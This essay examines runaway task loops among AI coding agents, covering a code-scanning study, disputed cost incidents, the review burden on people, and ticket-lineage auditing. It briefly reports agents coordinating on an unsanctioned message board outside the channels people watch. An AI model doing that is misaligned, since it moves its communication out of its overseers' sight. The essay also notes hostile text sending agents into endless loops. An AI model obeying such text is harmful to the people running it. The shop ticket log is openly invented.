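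In principle, changing the model or the program is an easy way to tell which one is at fault. The broken command is part of the program, so almost by definition the fault would remain with a different model. If the fault is in Opus 4.7, it should remain when the model runs in a different program. Nobody has published that test, which would mean running Opus 4.7 in several unrelated systems and checking whether it kept finding two more things in all of them.

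### Will better models stop by themselves?

This problem may disappear as models improve, since a model with better judgement should recognise a pointless ticket, notice a repeated request and know when the job is done. Some evidence supports this. GPT-6 Astra kept track of unfinished tasks that had confused GPT-5.5, and in *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, one model repeated more than twice as many steps as another.

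But newer models are not always better at stopping. The newest models that Wang and colleagues tested were worse than GPT-5.5 at recognising that a task was complete, and Yegge's trouble began with an upgrade. Both could be side effects of training models not to give up early or to check their work more thoroughly, which may also make them slower to treat a task as finished. Neither source tests this explanation, but if it is right, developers would have to train models specifically to stop at the right time, because improving their general ability would not be enough.

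A more capable reviewer can also find more real faults. If the gift-card ticket is worth having, finding five more problems like it is good work, but it raises m. That increase should end once the bugs run out, but a better model can also propose more improvements and justify them more convincingly.

Sometimes the model lacks the information that would settle the matter. The stronger judge in Park and Choi's experiment did well when it could see success in the files and badly when success depended on users it couldn't observe. They conclude that a better judge is not enough for goals that depend on such users. One pilot with one judge can't establish a general rule, and a future model might predict users much better. But no model can tell from the code whether the shop's owner still wants to pay for tidier test files.

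Cemri and Pan predicted in 2025 that better models would not be enough to prevent the failures they had catalogued. They compared multi-agent systems to organisations, which can fail badly even when every member is competent. The prediction has held up reasonably well for the connections between agents. Ash could not leave a conversation that kept giving it new turns, and the program would not accept the reports that Gas Town's polecats tried to submit.

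Better models will probably make some loops rarer, especially those where an agent repeats itself or misreads an error message. To find out how much rarer, a team could run successive models on the same queue with the same instructions and measure m for each. The team would also have to record how many of the new tasks were worth doing, because a model that files no tasks would have the lowest m.

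## How often do unbounded loops occur, and what have they cost?

Nobody has counted task loops across real issue trackers. The best measurement available comes from source code. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 agent projects for feedback paths that could keep triggering costly actions without an effective bound. They confirmed 68 such paths in 47 projects, or about one project in 140. Other reports describe loops that actually ran, but many are second-hand.

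### Finding a loop without running the program

The projects are Python applications on GitHub with at least one star (roughly a user's bookmark). Each uses one or more of eight frameworks, which are libraries for building agents. Hou and colleagues excluded tutorials, isolated examples and the frameworks themselves.

A text search for loops would have been of little use, because most loops in agent programs are harmless and some of the dangerous ones don't look like loops. In the LangGraph framework, for example, a developer can write one line that sends the model's requests to a tool and another that sends the tool's results back to the model. The two lines become a loop only when the framework runs them.

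The study's tool, IAL-Scan, therefore works in stages:

1. It translates each project into a common set of facts, such as where the program calls a model or a tool, where it adds to stored data, what determines whether it continues, and which limits exist.
2. It connects these facts in a graph that shows which step can lead to which, including the connections that the framework makes when the program runs.
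3. It looks for groups of steps in which every step can lead back to every other. It keeps a group if the program can reach it and if each round can call a model, run a tool or make the stored data grow.
4. It checks whether a bound covers the whole path.

The last check is the hardest. For example, an agent may be limited to ten turns, but an evaluator can reject its result and start it again. That limit doesn't cap the number of restarts, just as a 50-step limit on each run did not limit the coupon shop's queue. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a bound either.

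These stages left 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 filtered out those it classified as harmless, and two of the researchers independently checked the remaining 74. They rejected six, which were real feedback paths but each had a bound that the tool had missed, such as a framework's default limit of three iterations.

### What the unbounded paths look like

| What repeats without a bound | Paths | Share | Projects |
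|---|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 | 25.0% | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 23.5% | 11 |
| Conversations among several agents | 14 | 20.6% | 13 |
| Workflows whose steps form a cycle | 9 | 13.2% | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the program | 7 | 10.3% | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation and similar feedback | 5 | 7.4% | 4 |

One of the tool-call cases is in a virtual assistant that NVIDIA publishes as a blueprint. The program asks a model for a reply, which should contain either text or a request to use a tool. If it contains neither, the program adds the instruction "Respond with a real output" to the conversation and asks again. This is a reasonable way to handle an occasional empty reply, but the code doesn't count the attempts, so a model that keeps returning nothing will keep receiving the same instruction. Each request is also slightly longer than the last because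 the conversation includes another copy of the instruction.

Retries and tool calls make up almost half of the 68 paths, and they can repeat inside a single agent. The conversations and delegation are closer to agents creating work for one another. In 26 of these paths, the model's output determined when the program stopped. The frameworks offer limits for such cases, but developers had left them out, switched them off or put them where they didn't cover the repeating path.

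### Why 0.7% is not the rate of runaway agents

The 47 projects that could loop indefinitely are 0.7% of the total. Hou and colleagues did not observe them in use, and the NVIDIA assistant, for example, may never have received two empty replies in a row. A project with one star and no users also counts as much as one with thousands of users. The share of projects that have actually had a runaway loop could therefore be far lower than 0.7%.

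The figure could also be too low. The tool checks only Python code for eight frameworks, and it does not count agents that stay within their limits but achieve nothing. Most importantly for shared queues, it cannot follow a path that leaves the program, so it would miss a loop that runs through an issue tracker, like the coupon shop's.

We don't know how many unbounded paths the tool missed, even within its scope. When Hou and colleagues ran the analysis two more times, GPT-5.5 kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed paths, so it probably discarded some genuine ones the first time too. Three other models kept between 41 and 54.

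To look for unbounded paths that IAL-Scan had missed, the researchers also searched the code with OpenAI's Codex and with GPT-5.5 reading one file at a time. These two methods found seven more. But they covered only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, not the other 6,285. Codex ran out of time or failed in 75 of the 264, and GPT-5.5 read fewer than 40% of the files.

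Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which hostile text sent agents into endless action loops more than 80% of the time. That result is worrying for security, but experiments that provoke loops provide little evidence of how often agents enter them by accident.

### The $47,000 conversation

The most widely repeated incident is a conversation between two agents that supposedly cost $47,000. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* traces it to Teja Kusireddy, an engineer who published *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production* on the online outlet Towards AI. The news site TechStartups covered the story on November 14, 2025, according to Goryachev, who writes about failed handoffs between agents.

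The fullest summary is ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), which attributes the system to a company called GetOnStack. Four agents worked together to help users research market data. One asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and neither had any way to end the exchange. It ran for 11 days before anyone noticed.

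ZenML gives the cost of model calls as $127 in the first week, $891 in the second, $6,240 in the third and $18,400 in the fourth. These total $25,658, which is $21,342 less than the headline figure of $47,000, and the summary doesn't mention the gap.

Okodi, in *The AI Agent That Cost $47,000 While Everyone Thought It Was Working*, attributes the difference to infrastructure and computing costs that the original report did not itemise. This is possible but hard to believe. After the incident, the company built a much more elaborate infrastructure, with message queues, monitoring and cost controls, and even that costs only about $800 a month before any agents run, according to ZenML.

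Another possibility is that spending continued after the fourth week. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, Data Party THU's republished digest of the original, reports that the bill reached $18,400 in week four and describes the loop as "ultimately costing $47,000" before the shutdown. But ZenML says the team stopped the loop in week four. The $47,000 might instead be everything the team spent on its agents, as Kusireddy's title suggests, though the digest attributes the whole loss to the loop.

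The retellings also differ on how long it took to spend the $47,000. According to ZenML, it was spent over four weeks, and the loop ran for 11 days of that time. According to a freeCodeCamp tutorial, the loop ran for 11 days and cost $47,000 by itself. The two periods are compatible, but an 11-day loop cannot explain all the growth in cost over four weeks. If the loop ran until the end of the fourth week, it began during the third, so something else must have caused the sevenfold increase between the first week and the second. Perhaps more people were using the system.

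The date is uncertain too. The freeCodeCamp tutorial dates the loop to November 2025, but ZenML reports that the company spent six weeks afterwards building its new infrastructure. If that work was complete when Kusireddy wrote the account that TechStartups picked up, the loop had ended by early October. The tutorial may have used the date of the news instead of the date of the loop.

Later writers seem to have added some of the detail. Okodi describes an analysis agent and a verification agent that keep sending work back to each other, but says that the names are illustrative and that the mechanism is a guess based on how such systems usually fail. RapidFlow Automation presents much the same exchange as fact. Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse* (2026) gives the $47,000 figure for a different event, in which 23 coding agents ran unattended for 72 hours at a financial firm in spring 2026. It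 is more likely that the number was borrowed than that two incidents happened to cost the same amount.

Many of these writers had something to sell. GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent such failures, and ZenML warns that the account is partly promotional. Okodi was building a monitoring product. None of the versions includes an invoice or a log.

The core of the story is still believable. An engineer published an embarrassing account under his own name, and the failure he described is technically ordinary. Hou and colleagues found conversations with no turn limit in 13 projects. If the weekly figures are right, the loop cost at most about $25,000 in model calls, and probably somewhat less, since some of that money paid for normal use. The $47,000 figure is not reliable enough to use as the cost of a loop. The incident was also a conversation between agents, so it is weak evidence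 about queues in which tasks persist between runs.

### Sixteen agents and 47 tasks

The coupon shop more closely resembles a small business whose 16 agents assign work to each other through a task database. *How 16 AI Agents Assign Work to Each Other* (Warhol, 2026) describes this business. Warhol is one of the 16 agents, and the post carries a notice that the owner did not review it before publication.

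At first, any agent could delegate to any other without limits. Within 48 hours, according to the post, the queue held 47 tasks and nothing was getting done. Agents were passing work in circles, from A to B to C and back to A, and creating tasks instead of doing the work. The business then allowed only eight of the agents to delegate and capped the queue at five tasks.

No person had ordered these 47 tasks, and the incident seems to meet the definition of a task loop. However, agents that delegate in a circle may either pass the task on and finish their runs, so that it keeps moving and every step costs money, or wait for each other's results in a deadlock, where nothing moves and little money is spent. A queue of 47 stuck tasks fits either explanation, and Warhol doesn't report how many tasks the agents created or how many calls they made.

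Forty-seven tasks is a modest number, about three per agent, and many human teams have longer backlogs. The post gives no cost for the episode, but it belongs to a series about running all 16 agents on $200 a month, so the loss was probably small.

The evidence is also weak. A language model can easily invent a plausible anecdote, no person checked this one, and the post includes no logs from those two days. The post also advertises a $19 toolkit based on the system. The anecdote usefully illustrates how a shared queue might fail, but a single unverified example can't show that such failures are common.

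### A flood that people had asked for

Agents can create an enormous number of tasks without being in a loop, as they did for Effect, an open-source library for the programming language TypeScript. One of its maintainers describes the case in *Astra vs. The Boys* (Arnaldi, 2026). In September 2026, Kit Langton, a developer at the company Anomaly, found a bug in which Effect could deliver the same message more than once. He had agents running on OpenAI's Astra model look for similar bugs. By September 7, he had opened 207 pull requests, 206 of them within three days.

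The maintainers had practically invited this. Langton offered to have "an unreasonable number of agents" examine the code, and Tim Smart, who handled most of the reviews, told him to go ahead. Smart asked him to label the pull requests for review in bulk and not to send a hundred a day, so Langton gave his agents a target of 99. When the count reached 43, another maintainer called it a rookie number.

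The maintainers merged 195 of the 207 pull requests (94%). The merged changes fixed real faults, such as a cleanup routine that could delete newer data and a function that lost part of a list. The maintainers closed the other 12 but fixed two of those problems another way.

This was not a task loop, because the work was useful and a person had ordered it. It also involved hardly any recursion. The pull requests came from one search of the code rather than from one another, and Arnaldi mentions only a handful of follow-up changes, so their mean offspring was probably close to zero. Smart used his own agents to investigate and revise the submissions, but he assigned the work and reviewed the results himself.

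Even so, the agents did not stop by themselves. On the first evening, Langton admitted that he had forgotten to check on the session. By the next morning, the total had passed 99, though Smart ruled that his limit applied per day. The flood ended on the third day. The obvious bugs were apparently running out, and Smart noticed that the agents had moved on to obscure cases in the project's internal tools. He decided that the remaining bugs weren't worth the trouble and asked Langton to turn the agents off.

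Nobody has published the bill for the model. The project used up its quota of machines for running tests, and pull requests piled up until a hosting company donated more capacity. Smart's time was probably the scarcest resource, and a model provider's bill would not include it. He merged 193 of the pull requests and reported having to fix up every one, because the findings were good but the code was average. One change to the handling of line endings came with 90 test cases, and he kept three.

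### Large bills with different causes

A large bill, like a large number of pull requests, is weak evidence of a loop. Pike's *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* describes a team whose agents cost about as much as a good engineer and delivered many improvements. The team soon cut the spending without losing much speed. NineTwoThree's *The Slot Machine That Codes* (2026) reports that Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, ran about a hundred agents for a month and used $1.3 million worth of tokens. His employer, OpenAI, paid the bill, which he presented as proof that autonomous agents work at scale.

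People can also set a task to repeat and forget about it. AI Productivity's *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* describes a developer who had Claude check his open pull requests every 30 minutes and then went to bed. The check ran 46 times in 26 hours, started each time by a schedule rather than by an agent creating work. In a repost of the developer's own account, u/procrastinator_eng explains that the $6,000 also covers a long analytics session, so the cost of the repeated check alone is unknown.

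According to the account, a simple repetition can become expensive because each call to the model includes the entire conversation so far. If every check adds the same amount of text, the 46th sends 46 times as much as the first, and all 46 together send 1,081 times as much. A loop's hourly cost can therefore rise even if the loop runs no faster. Providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed, but not every repeated call qualifies for the discount.

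The clearest report of agents creating more agents on their own concerns Claude Code. According to NineTwoThree, a user reported in June 2026 that helper agents were starting their own helpers, up to 50 levels deep. In one session, they used four million tokens in less than five minutes, which exhausted the user's allowance for five hours. Anthropic marked the bug as critical. The timing is consistent with *Claude Code Daily Briefing* (2026), an unofficial newsletter, which lists the ability of helpers to start helpers as new on June 10, five days before the report. But NineTwoThree also blames a similar loop for an outage on June 2, which is hard to reconcile with the June 10 date.

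Other reports involve a single agent that got stuck. *Codex got stuck in a 9-hour loop*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes an agent that kept announcing the same small change and then compressing its history to free up space. The loop used up a week's allowance. In *Why do subagents get stuck in summary loops?*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports stopping an endless search after it had used more than 100 million tokens. freeCodeCamp mentions a case from July 2025 in which Claude Code supposedly ran up between $16,000 and $50,000 in charges in five hours, but it names no source, and the upper figure is about three times the lower one.

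### What the record can say about frequency and cost

None of these sources gives a rate for unbounded loops, which would require both the number of loops and the number of chances for one to occur. The code study provides the number of chances but didn't observe any loops in operation. The incident reports give a number of loops, but nobody knows how many others went unreported or how many similar systems ran without trouble. The count of nearly 250,000 pull requests that AI agents both wrote and reviewed is also only a number of chances, because it doesn't include the rounds of revision that followed.

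The published incidents are also unrepresentative. People are more likely to write about a loop that ran up a large bill than one that cost $12 and ended when somebody closed a laptop, especially if they sell monitoring software. This makes loops look more expensive than they usually are, and may also make them look rarer, since the cheap ones rarely get reported.

The public record on loops in shared queues consists mainly of Warhol's anecdote and Yegge's description of Gas Town, and neither includes a count of the tasks that agents created for each other. This doesn't show that such loops are rare, because a company that found one in its private tracker would have little reason to publish it.

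The cost of a loop depends on how fast it runs and how long it takes someone to stop it, and both vary widely. The two chat agents that Shapira and colleagues left talking used about 60,000 tokens in nine days, or roughly five per minute. The multiplying helpers in Claude Code used at least 800,000 per minute, more than 100,000 times as fast. An average cost per loop would mean little, even if someone had the data to calculate it. A team can learn more by working out how much its own agents could spend in an hour and how many hours might pass before anyone looked.

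## Why are these loops hard for people to notice and reconstruct?

People miss loops because each step looks like ordinary work, and a team can't stop a loop it hasn't noticed. To prevent the next one, the team also has to work out how the loop began. Even a team that spots a loop within an hour may be unable to do this, because nobody recorded which task led to which.

### Every step looks like work

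When agents keep removing and restoring the spaces in the shop's old coupon codes, every fix passes review and solves the problem on its ticket. Nothing crashes, so nobody gets an error message. Only one of these tickets is open at a time, so the queue looks healthy. A manager who compares this month with last month will see more closed tickets and more merged pull requests, which are usually good signs.

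A large bill eventually reveals a loop, but that can take a while. The agents in the $47,000 story supposedly talked for 11 days before anyone noticed. Agents can also coordinate outside the channels that people watch. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents did this on an unsanctioned message board.

### Requests, runs and chains

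In a post about TokenOps, its system for controlling agents' costs, Microsoft distinguishes a request from a run. A request is a single call to a language model, while a run is a whole task, from the first call to the last, including retries, helper agents and handoffs to other services.

Most cost controls are gateways, programs that sit between the agents and the model provider. A gateway checks each request against a limit for an API key, the credential that identifies the customer. It has no record of which requests belong to the same run. If an agent gets a poor search result and tries again a few hundred times, each request is cheap and looks normal. The monthly bill shows the total for the key but not which run caused it. Some gateways block further calls once a key has used up its budget, which limits the damage but still doesn't identify the run responsible.

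Even a budget for the whole run can fail if each agent counts only its own spending. Microsoft's developers gave two agents a shared run and a budget of $2, but because the agents kept separate counts, together they could have spent $4 while every check passed. The system had passed all its tests. The developers fixed the problem by having both agents record their spending in a shared ledger.

An issue tracker adds another level, because each ticket normally starts a new run. At $2 per run, a chain of 60 tickets costs $120 without any run reaching a $5 limit. Microsoft's method would catch this only if each ticket passed the original run's identifier to the agent that picks it up.

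### More changes than people can read

People might still notice a loop if they read the changes that agents make. The best evidence on whether they do is *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

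The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and people continued to approve about half of the pull requests without any comment.

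Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier changes did not rise. This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It doesn't show that automated review is as good as human review, because, as He and colleagues acknowledge, reverts miss many defects and maintenance problems. The company also had unusually favourable conditions, including unlimited spending on AI tools.

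People reviewed a smaller share of all pull requests as the volume grew, and the study does not show that they neglected the agents' work in particular. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-authored were just as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments.

The study mainly shows how little the usual measures reveal about task loops. In the coupon cycle, each fix undoes the previous one under a new title, so it might never count as a revert. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Without data from the issue tracker, however, He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or with faults in new AI-written code. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an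 AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. But that check covered only follow-ups by the same author in the same repository within two weeks, and a loop may pass between several accounts.

A modest loop would also have been hard to see in this company's bills. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Larger changes and heavier use could explain the whole increase.

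Human review may be even less common where people run many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI-written pull requests, so some of the gap reflects how these contributors already worked.

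### Where the lineage gets lost

Someone who suspects a loop then has to find out who created the tickets, and the account name often doesn't help. In a survey described in Security Point Break's *AI Agent Overload* (2026), 43% of organisations used shared or generic accounts for agents, and 31% said that agents sometimes operated under a person's identity. The Cloud Security Alliance, which published the survey, reported in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) that 68% could not clearly tell agents from people. Security Point Break's wording is "very clearly", which is milder because some of these organisations may manage reasonably well. Aembit, which sells identity management for software, commissioned the survey. Researchers looking from outside have the same difficulty. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb could not firmly attribute 38% of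 their candidate pull requests to an agent.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses "attribution gap" for actions that have valid credentials but that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. It cites another survey, in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions across all their environments, and infers that about three quarters of deployments may lack accountability. This inference is too strong, because an organisation that can trace its agents everywhere except in one old system would fall outside the 28%. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the survey question as being about tracing an action to "a human or system", so even some of the 28% may be unable to trace actions to a person.

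Links between tickets and the resulting work are usually optional. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular GitHub repositories up to August 2025. It contains only 4,923 links to issues, so at most 15% of the pull requests had one. Many of the others may never have had an issue, for instance because a developer instructed the agent directly. A link also shows only that an issue and a pull request are related, not that work on one ticket led an agent to file another.

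Chains also cross several tools. An alert may start in a monitoring system, become a ticket in Jira and end as a pull request on GitHub, and each system has its own numbering and log. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, point out that copying an agent's output into a ticketing system can strip away the record of how the agent produced it. When a chain passes through several companies' products, there may be no single company that has the whole record.

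### Guesses that read like findings

A ticket's text can be as misleading as its account name. Armin Ronacher, who works on the open-source coding agent Pi, describes the problem in *Building Pi With Pi*. Pi's developers often ask Pi to reproduce the bug described in an issue and propose a fix, so the issue's text becomes part of the agent's instructions.

Many of these issues begin with something a user observed. The user then has an agent write the report, and the agent adds a supposed cause, a possible fix and references to code that may be unrelated. It states the observation and the guesses in the same confident tone. Pi then treats the guesses as evidence and investigates in the direction they suggest. Ronacher's team tells Pi not to trust any analysis in an issue, but this works only partly, because the first agent has often turned one narrow observation into a broad set of hypotheses.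 Ronacher would prefer reports to contain only the command the user ran, what the user expected, what happened and the exact error.

Such guesses can accumulate as agents pass work to one another. Suppose the shop's monitoring agent sees 12 failed checkouts and files a ticket saying the coupon service is too slow. A coding agent makes the service faster, and a reviewing agent files a ticket to extend the improvement to gift cards. An engineer who reads the last ticket will find a reference to a slow service, though nobody measured its speed. With complete lineage, the engineer could trace the work back to the first ticket, but would still have to check whether its claim was true.

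The volume makes such checks harder. Over 90 days, Pi's tracker received 3,145 issues and pull requests from outside the company, and a rule automatically closed 2,504 of them because the submitters were not yet approved contributors. The rule applies to good and bad submissions alike, so this number is weak evidence of their quality. The merge rate is better evidence, as the maintainers eventually merged only 60 of the 714 pull requests that the rule had closed, or about 8%. Ronacher traces some of the low-quality submissions to OpenClaw agents and to add-on instructions that seem to encourage agents to create issues. Some people did not realise that they had filed anything, so they could hardly help to explain where the submissions came from. These submissions were not a task loop, though, since they came from outside and the rule stopped most of them.

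### An audit of ten tickets

A loop is fairly easy to reconstruct with the right records. The invented log below covers a few days at the coupon shop. A ticket's parent is the ticket whose work led to it. Its root is the human request that started the chain, and its depth is the number of steps from that request. Its creator is the person or agent who filed it, whichever account they used, and its trigger is the event that prompted them to file it.

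| Ticket | Request | Parent | Root | Depth | Creator | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accept coupon codes with stray spaces | none | 1 | 0 | Employee | Customer complaint |
| 2 | Fix the same flaw in the gift-card field | 1 | 1 | 1 | Reviewing agent | New pull request |
| 3 | Restore the spaces in old coupon codes | 1 | 1 | 1 | Testing agent | Failed test after a merge |
| 4 | Show the delivery date at checkout | none | 4 | 0 | Employee | Planning meeting |
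| 5 | Accept coupon codes with stray spaces | 3 | 1 | 2 | Monitoring agent | Failed checkouts |
| 6 | Add a test for the gift-card field | 2 | 1 | 2 | Reviewing agent | New pull request |
| 7 | Restore the spaces in old coupon codes | 5 | 1 | 3 | Testing agent | Failed test after a merge |
| 8 | Rename the gift-card test | 6 | 1 | 3 | Reviewing agent | New pull request |
| 9 | Accept coupon codes with stray spaces | 7 | 1 | 4 | Monitoring agent | Failed checkouts |
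| 10 | Shorten the delivery date's label | 4 | 4 | 1 | Reviewing agent | New pull request |

Published templates contain most of these fields. The sample record in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has identifiers for the overall workflow, the calling task and both agents, which roughly correspond to the root, parent and creator. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a numbered entry for every handoff, and the number gives the depth.

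To draw the graph, the engineer connects each ticket to its parent:

```
1 --+-- 2 --- 6 --- 8
    |
    +-- 3 --- 5 --- 7 --- 9

4 ----- 10
```

Eight of the ten tickets trace back to one customer's complaint. Counting the tickets at each depth gives the size of each generation. The complaint's generations have 1, 2, 2, 2 and 1 tickets, and the delivery date's have 1 and 1. If the agents have finished tickets 1 to 7 and are still working on the rest, seven finished tickets have led to eight new ones, a mean of about 1.14 offspring per ticket. Dividing by all ten tickets would give 0.8, which is misleadingly low because three of them have not yet had time to lead to anything. Ten tickets are far too few to tell whether the queue is growing.

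The cycle is not visible in the graph because a ticket's parent always exists before the ticket does, so the lines can never lead back to where they started. The repetition is in the requests. As the engineer follows the parents back from ticket 9 through 7, 5, 3 and 1, the requests alternate between accepting stray spaces and restoring the old ones. If the engineer merges tickets with the same request, 1, 5 and 9 become one point, 3 and 7 become another, and the lines between the two points run in both directions.

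Real tickets would not repeat each other word for word, so comparing the code is safer. If the fix for ticket 5 removes what the fix for ticket 3 added, the work is looping, however the agents describe it. To count as a loop, the requests also have to repeat along a single chain. The same request under two unrelated roots may just be a duplicate.

The fix is clear once someone reads tickets 3 and 5 together. The checkout has to ignore stray spaces without removing those that belong to old codes. The gift-card branch is harder to assess because it contains no repetition, so somebody has to decide whether renaming a test was worth a ticket.

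### What is lost without the parent field

Suppose the shop recorded everything except each ticket's parent. The root and depth would still show how many tickets each request caused and how large each generation was. But tickets 5 and 6 could each have come from 2 or 3, tickets 7 and 8 could each have come from 5 or 6, and ticket 9 could have come from 7 or 8. Each of these five tickets has two possible parents, so 2⁵ = 32 graphs would fit the records.

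Software would probably calculate the root and depth from the parent, so without the parent, all three would be missing. Each of the agents' eight tickets could then have come from any earlier ticket, which allows 1 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 = 120,960 graphs. If the agents also used employees' accounts, any ticket might instead be a new human request, and the number rises to 10!, or 3,628,800.

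An engineer who read the tickets could rule out nearly all of these graphs and would probably notice the alternating requests, but could not be sure whether ticket 9 resulted from the fix for ticket 7 or from a new fault that looked the same. The shop also could not work out what the original complaint had cost or which kinds of ticket lead to the most further work.

Losing only some of the parents can be just as bad, because the links that close a cycle can be the hardest to record. When a reviewing agent files a ticket while working on another one, software can fill in the parent automatically. After a failed test, the pipeline's log shows which merge came before it. But the monitoring agent reacts to failed checkouts, and nothing in that alert points to ticket 3. If the parents of tickets 5 and 9 are blank, the ticket log appears to contain four short, unrelated chains, and a search from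 ticket 9 ends immediately without finding the cycle.

### Research on execution provenance

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that ordinary logs cannot, in general, show which assignment an action belonged to. In one of its examples, an agent reads two documents, searches a chat channel, posts a draft there and writes a report. The same log fits one assignment if these five actions are grouped by time, two if they are grouped by tool, and five if they are grouped by technical trace.

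The proof is that if the log contains no information about assignments, changing the assignments doesn't change the log. (Another of the paper's examples, with six actions, doesn't work because the two groupings it compares are identical, but the proof doesn't depend on it.) The result is almost true by definition, but it means that a team cannot solve the problem by collecting more logs of the same kind. Session numbers are not enough either, because one assignment can take several sessions and the numbers don't show which session started which.

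Mishra and Sharad propose recording the assignment and its parent when an agent acts, and marking the entry as unknown if that information is missing. In a small test, this added 247 bytes and usually less than a third of a millisecond per action, so overhead is not a good reason to leave lineage out. But their method covers only actions that pass through the recording software, and they tested it on simulated workflows and a small local system, not on a company's issue tracker.

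Nian and colleagues make a related point about checking whether agents followed rules. If a rule requires a person to approve certain actions but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether agents followed the rule, however many events it contains. They also describe a program that checks every tool call before it runs and keeps a signed record, adding a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per call. The record identifies the agent that acted more reliably than it identifies the chain of agents that led to the action. *SARC* (2026) warns that a log can look complete without showing on whose behalf an agent acted, and therefore records the whole chain back to the original person.

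Recovering the lineage later works much less well. Nian and colleagues report on a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text as the model writes it. With all the agents' names removed, it correctly attributed 22–24% of the output, compared with 0–4% for other methods, which still left most of the output without a correct attribution. The method also identifies only which agent wrote a passage, not which task caused another, and it helps only if somebody set it up in advance.

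*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, explains why some links are more reliable than others. Software can log that an event started a run, but whether something influenced an agent's decision has to be inferred, for example by repeating the run without it. An agent's own explanation is the weakest evidence, and the order of events alone is not evidence of a link. An engineer could test the link between tickets 3 and 5 by undoing the fix for ticket 3 in a copy of the shop and checking whether the checkouts still fail.

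None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey tests whether a system can reconstruct a complete chain, and none of the surveyed systems is reported to protect its records against later changes. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a way to protect them. Each agent signs what it passes on and links it to the previous step, so an outside auditor can verify the chain. But the full record comes back when the task is complete, which makes the method hard to use for a task that keeps leading to others. Signatures are also more useful against a dishonest agent than against an accidental loop, where the usual problem is that a field was left blank.

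A correct parent number for each task is more useful for finding a loop than every agent's full transcript. Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, acknowledge that finished code doesn't preserve the reasons behind it, but argue that attaching the whole conversation only gives reviewers something else to read. Transcripts also contain abandoned ideas and sometimes passwords.

### Auditors that create work

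When people can't read everything, agents can do the auditing. But an auditing agent also writes reports, which another agent may turn into tasks, as could happen to the housekeeping reports in Peli's Agent Factory. If each task in the shop leads to an average of 0.85 others and one audit in ten leads to a new ticket, auditing every task raises that average to 0.95 and triples the work that each request creates.

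*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey of developers in which 13% to 23%, depending on the task, used AI to write review comments autonomously, and 14% had agents send other agents to review pull requests. It also suggests that growing volume led developers to adopt AI review, so teams may be most tempted to add auditing agents when their queues are already growing.

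Auditing is still worth doing, though the objection is a good reason to be careful about where an auditor's reports go. Most of the audit above needs no language model. An ordinary program can follow parent numbers, count generations, list unusually long chains, and show the results to an engineer on a page that no agent reads. A model is more useful for deciding whether two differently worded tickets are for the same task, and it can do this without permission to file tickets.

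## How can a platform keep one agent's output from starting another?

A platform can break a loop by stopping one agent's output from triggering another agent, without judging whether any task in the loop is worthwhile. Email programs needed a similar rule long before coding agents existed.

### Email that identifies itself as automatic

Suppose two colleagues go on holiday and both switch on automatic replies. If one emails the other just before leaving, the holiday notice that comes back triggers another notice, and the two programs could keep answering each other until somebody returns. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a proposed internet standard also known as RFC 3834, sets out how to prevent this. It also covers a branching version called "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which each message triggers several more.

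In email, the main remedy is the "Auto-Submitted" field in a message's header, which mail programs read but people rarely see. The field's value is "auto-replied" for an automatic reply and "auto-generated" for a scheduled message, such as a nightly report. A program that finds any value other than "no" should not respond, so one holiday notice does not trigger another.

Moore adds other precautions in case a program ignores the field. A responder should send the same notice to the same person only once every seven days by default, which would slow a loop to one notice a week. It should answer only one address per message, which prevents branching. It may also leave the return address empty so that other programs can't reply automatically. These measures depend on programmers following the recommendations, and email addresses are easy to forge, so Moore expected them to limit the damage from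 attacks rather than prevent them.

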